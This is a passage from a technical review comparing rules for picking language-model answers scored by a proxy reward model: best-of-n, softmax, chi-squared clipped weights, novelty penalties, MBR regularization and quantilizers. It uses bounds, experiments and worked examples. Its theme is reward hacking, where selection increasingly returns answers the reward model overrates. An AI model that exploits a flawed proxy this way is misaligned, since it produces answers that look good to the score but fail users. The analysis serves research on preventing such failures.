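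Even at the best n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the lowest possible regret for any method shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing the error a thousandfold thus improves the guarantee for best-of-n only a hundredfold. To close this gap, Huang and colleagues penalize the χ² divergence from the reference policy. If w is the factor by which the sampler changes an answer's probability, this divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. The objective is then

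E_ref[w·r] − (1/2γ)·E_ref[(w − 1)²],

where γ plays a similar role to the inverse temperature. Differentiating with respect to w, with a multiplier to keep the average of w at 1, gives a weight that is linear in the score:

w = max( 0, γ·(r − τ) )

The cut-off τ is chosen so that the weights average 1. With a KL penalty, the logarithm of w, rather than w itself, would be linear in the reward, as in the softmax. In the pool of four, γ = 4 gives τ = 0.433 and selection probabilities of 0%, 6.7%, 36.7% and 56.7%.

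The difference is greatest for badly overrated answers. If a pool contains 999 answers with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus one faulty answer with a score of 3, the softmax at β = 3 returns the faulty answer 56% of the time. Clipped linear weights with γ = 4 return it about 1% of the time, although they favor high scores among the ordinary answers slightly more than the softmax does. This protection disappears in a very small pool. If the top score in the pool of four were 3 instead of 1, the clipped linear rule would always pick that answer.

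Huang and colleagues use rejection sampling to draw from the weighted distribution:

1. Draw and score n answers, sort them, and find the τ for which their weights average 1.
2. Go through n further answers in turn and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the largest weight that any score could receive. (In their experiments, the researchers reused the answers from step 1.)
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one additional draw if none is accepted.

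For scores between 0 and 1, M is at most 1 + γ, so the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to γ. Rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can require exp(β) draws, or about 22,000 at β = 10.

The rule's regret is at most of order √C·ε + C/γ + γ·ε². Raising γ reduces the loss from holding back but increases the loss from the proxy's errors. Setting γ = √C/ε makes the bound of order √C·ε, which is the best any method can guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in some cases, KL-regularized selection misses this rate at every temperature.

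The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, because n no longer controls the strength of selection. Soft best-of-n shares this feature, since its output also stabilizes as the pool grows. The true reward doesn't have to keep rising under either rule. Huang and colleagues note that their rule's accuracy may fall as n grows if it started above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

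Tests of the χ² rule used mathematics and chemistry questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models, the rule had higher average accuracy than best-of-n in eight of twelve comparisons. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, OASST, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the χ² rule raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. Many of the other differences were also within the margin.

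This comparison favors the new rule, because the researchers chose the best γ for each case but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. They suspect that the gaps are small because the answers were either right or wrong. The best policy then picks evenly among the right answers, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is then close to optimal.

Clipped linear weights also appear in research on grant funding, where many funders now award some grants by lottery among applications of similar quality. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of funding by more than 0.3. Their lottery multiplies each score by a fixed slope, adds a constant, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, using the same constant for every applicant so that the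 probabilities add up to the number of awards. With a single award, this is sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax, and it gives the same probabilities as the χ² weights applied directly to a pool.

Goldberg and colleagues compared the clipped linear rule with top-k softmax sampling, which extends the softmax to several winners. When both rules had the same limit on how much a small change in the scores could change the probabilities, the clipped linear rule lost less expected score, both in their worst-case analysis and on review data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation.

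When two candidates' scores differ by g, the softmax picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)). This probability rises with slope β/4 at g = 0 and then flattens out. The clipped linear rule can keep the slope at β/4 until the probability reaches 1 at g = 2/β. Its largest expected loss in score over all gaps is 0.25/β, compared with 0.278/β for the softmax.

The loss here is measured in the reviewers' own scores, so the result assumes those scores are right on average. It supports clipped linear weights as protection against small random changes in a score, but doesn't address a reward model that consistently ranks bad answers at the top.

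### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

The softmax doesn't account for how reliable each score is. Yu, Wu and Block try to correct for this in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They subtract a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar answer and return the candidate with the highest corrected score. This is a form of pessimism, the practice in reinforcement learning of judging an uncertain option by a low estimate of its value.

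The penalty comes from a small network that learns what the reward model's internal state looks like on ordinary answers:

1. Sample answers from the reference policy to a set of training prompts. No labels are needed.
2. For each answer, record the state T(y) at a chosen layer of the frozen reward model.
3. Train a separate predictor P to reproduce T(y) from the text.
4. For new candidates, use the squared error ‖P(y) − T(y)‖² as the measure of unfamiliarity, and select the answer with the highest value of r(y) − η·‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

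The predictor should do well on text like its training data and badly on unusual text. Game-playing agents use the same kind of prediction error as a reward for exploring new situations, which explains the paper's title. Each candidate requires about as much extra computation as scoring it once more.

In the main tests, Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers per problem and the OASST reward model scored them. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512:

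| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large n. The paper reports gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K, but these are relative figures. The second compares the new method at its best n with hard selection at n = 512. When both methods use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. The text also describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, although it fell by 1.5 points after its peak.

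On the two tests outside the predictor's training data, the penalty worked better without the reward model's score, which meant simply choosing the most ordinary-looking answer. The paper's examples suggest that formatting accounts for some of the benefit. A long, wrong answer that ignored the requested format ranked first of 1,000 by the reward model and 996th after the penalty. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might have produced some of the same improvement.

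The method depends on a predictor that isn't too accurate. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's state with about half the error, yet the best accuracy fell from around 82% to around 80%, presumably because they also predicted unusual answers well. Using a randomly initialized network as the target worked much worse, with at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512. The penalty's weight mattered less, with similar results when its share of the combined score was between 0.6 and 1.

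The theoretical analysis uses a simplified model. Answers are vectors from a normal distribution, and both rewards are linear functions of them. The proxy agrees with the true reward on a few relevant directions but also responds to irrelevant ones. If the relevant and irrelevant parts are independent, with standard deviations s and e in the score, then best-of-n achieves a fraction

1/√(1 + e²/s²)

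of the true reward that a perfect proxy would have found. With s = e, this is 71% for every n. Penalizing the irrelevant directions lets the selection look for answers where they are small, and under the paper's conditions the fraction approaches 100% as n grows.

This model can't produce the decline after an initial rise that the method is meant to prevent, because when the score and the true reward are jointly normal, the winner's expected true reward either steadily rises or steadily falls with n. The analysis shows that a good penalty can recover value lost to noise, but the evidence on reward hacking comes from the experiments.

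The rule always takes the highest corrected score, so it has no cap on the likelihood factor below n. If a flawed kind of answer is common in the reference policy's output, the predictor will treat it as familiar and the penalty won't help. The penalty also lowers the scores of good answers that are unusual. Softening has different weaknesses, and a user can combine the two methods by applying the softmax to the corrected scores.

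### Closeness to the other candidates

Jinnai and colleagues, in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), measure familiarity by comparing the candidates with one another instead of training a predictor. They add a term to the score that favors answers close to the rest of the pool. The term is based on minimum Bayes risk, a rule from machine translation that picks the candidate most similar on average to the others.

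The term approximates a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For a rule that always returns the same answer y, this equals the average distance from y to an answer from the reference policy, and the pool gives an estimate of it.

Suppose eight of ten candidates have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the other two have a similarity of 0.2 to every other candidate. The average similarity to the other nine is 0.74 for a typical candidate and 0.2 for an odd one. If an odd candidate scores 1.0 and the best typical one scores 0.8, the rule selects the typical one once the weight on similarity exceeds about 0.37.

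According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, the method improved on best-of-n as n grew, but the number of comparisons rises with the square of n, reaching about 131,000 pairs for a pool of 512. The rule also depends on typical answers being safer, so it disadvantages a correct answer that the reference policy rarely produces. Unlike the softmax, it can distinguish between two candidates with the same score, but it is deterministic and has no general cap on the likelihood factor below n.

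### Judging by win rate

In March 2026, Adam Block, who co-wrote both the χ² paper and the one on unfamiliar answers, defended plain best-of-n with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that expected true reward is often the wrong measure, because the human preference data used to train reward models consists only of comparisons between answers. They instead use the win rate, which is the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. This equals the average true percentile.

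They also use a pairwise error ε for the proxy, which is the chance that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not ε.

Their bound has a second ingredient. Choose a number M and ask how much of the best policy's output stays out of reach if no answer may become more than M times as likely. A policy that always returns one of the best 5% of answers makes each of them 20 times as likely, so half of its output is out of reach at M = 10. Call this share the excess. Sriraman and Block prove that every selection rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times

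M·ε + excess, at the best choice of M,

and that best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this up to a logarithmic factor.

Best-of-n looks better when judged by win rate than by expected reward, because win rate limits how much a rare answer can matter. In the examples where best-of-n looks poor in expected reward, a few unlikely answers have very high true reward. A rule that misses them loses a lot of expected reward but hardly any win rate.

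If no two answers tie, a short argument removes the logarithmic factor and also covers the other rules:

1. Limiting the best policy to a factor of M costs at most the excess. Judging the result by the proxy instead of the true reward changes its win rate by at most M·ε.
2. By the proxy's ranking, no policy with this limit has a win rate above 1 − 1/(2M).
3. Best-of-n with n = 2M has a proxy win rate of 2M/(2M + 1), which is higher.
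4. Judging best-of-n by the true reward again costs at most 2M·ε.

The regret is therefore at most the excess plus 3M·ε. Soft selection on percentiles with β = 2M and a large pool has almost the same guarantee, because it also satisfies step 3 and its likelihood cap is only slightly above 2M. So optimality in win rate is not a reason to prefer hard selection to soft selection on percentiles.

These guarantees also require much better reward models than those available. A reward model that picks the better of two answers 75% of the time has a pairwise error of 0.25, so the error term, 3M·ε, already exceeds 1 at M = 2. To keep that term below 0.1 at M = 10, the reward model would have to be right in about 99.7% of comparisons. Published win rates also usually compare a language model with a strong outside opponent, such as GPT-4, instead of the reference policy. Sriraman and Block extend their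 bounds to that case, but the bounds then grow with the largest ratio, over all answers, of the opponent's probability to the reference policy's, which could be enormous.

Best-of-n can suffer from reward hacking if n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that keeps the top n/M candidates, rounded up, and returns one of them at random. They derive it by penalizing only the amount by which an output's probability exceeds M times its probability under the reference policy. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they don't cite Taylor's work. Its regret is at most of order M·ε + excess + 1/n, so increasing n doesn't weaken the guarantee.

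The paper says this provably eliminates reward hacking, but that is true only of the bound. If the reward model ranks the worst 20% of answers at the top, the variant with M = 10 returns only bad answers once the pool is large, and the true reward falls as n grows. Because of the rounding, adding a candidate can also slightly lower the average proxy percentile. At M = 10, the average is 0.909 with 10 candidates, 0.875 with 11 and 0.929 with 20, so it makes sense to choose n as a multiple of M.

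The paper contains no experiments. It supports its claim that earlier approaches are suboptimal by proving that the χ² rule's regret can be arbitrarily many times that of the new variant on specially constructed problems. It gives no such proof for soft best-of-n.

### Which measure favors which rule

Three of these rules each have the highest expected score under a different constraint: the quantilizer for a given limit on the largest likelihood factor, the softmax for a given KL divergence, and the clipped linear rule for a given χ² divergence. The table shows each rule's average proxy percentile when scores are percentiles and, for all rules but best-of-n, the pool is large. The rules in each column are matched on that column's measure, at the value the softmax has at β = 10, with n treated as continuous.

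| Rule | Same largest factor (10) | Same KL (1.30 nats) | Same χ² divergence (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.900 |
| Clipped linear | 0.933 | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| Best-of-n | 0.909 | 0.899 | 0.905 |
| Softmax | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Which column matters most depends on the errors the user wants to guard against. A cap on the largest factor protects against any rare and harmful type of answer. A cap on the χ² divergence limits the damage from errors whose mean square is known. The KL divergence is a natural measure of how far the model has moved from its usual behavior, but capping it gives weaker protection against rare, large errors.

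None of these columns shows the true reward. The next table does so for the reward model that moves the worst answers to the top, with all four rules set to a largest factor of 10:

| Rule | 0.1% faulty | 1% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.150 |
| Clipped linear | 0.924 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.216 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.235 |

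When faults are rare, the quantilizer does best because it picks only from the top tenth of the ranking, with equal probability. When 20% of answers are faulty, the whole top tenth is bad, and the softmax does better because it sometimes returns an answer from further down. But a random draw, at 0.5, does better than all four rules.

These true rewards are average percentiles, so they are also win rates, and a win rate doesn't measure how bad a bad answer is. Suppose one rule returns an answer at the 90th percentile 95% of the time and the worst possible answer otherwise, while another always returns an answer at the 80th percentile. The first has the higher win rate, 0.855 against 0.80. That ranking is probably right if the worst answer is a clumsy paragraph, but most users would prefer the second rule if the worst answer is a command that deletes their files.
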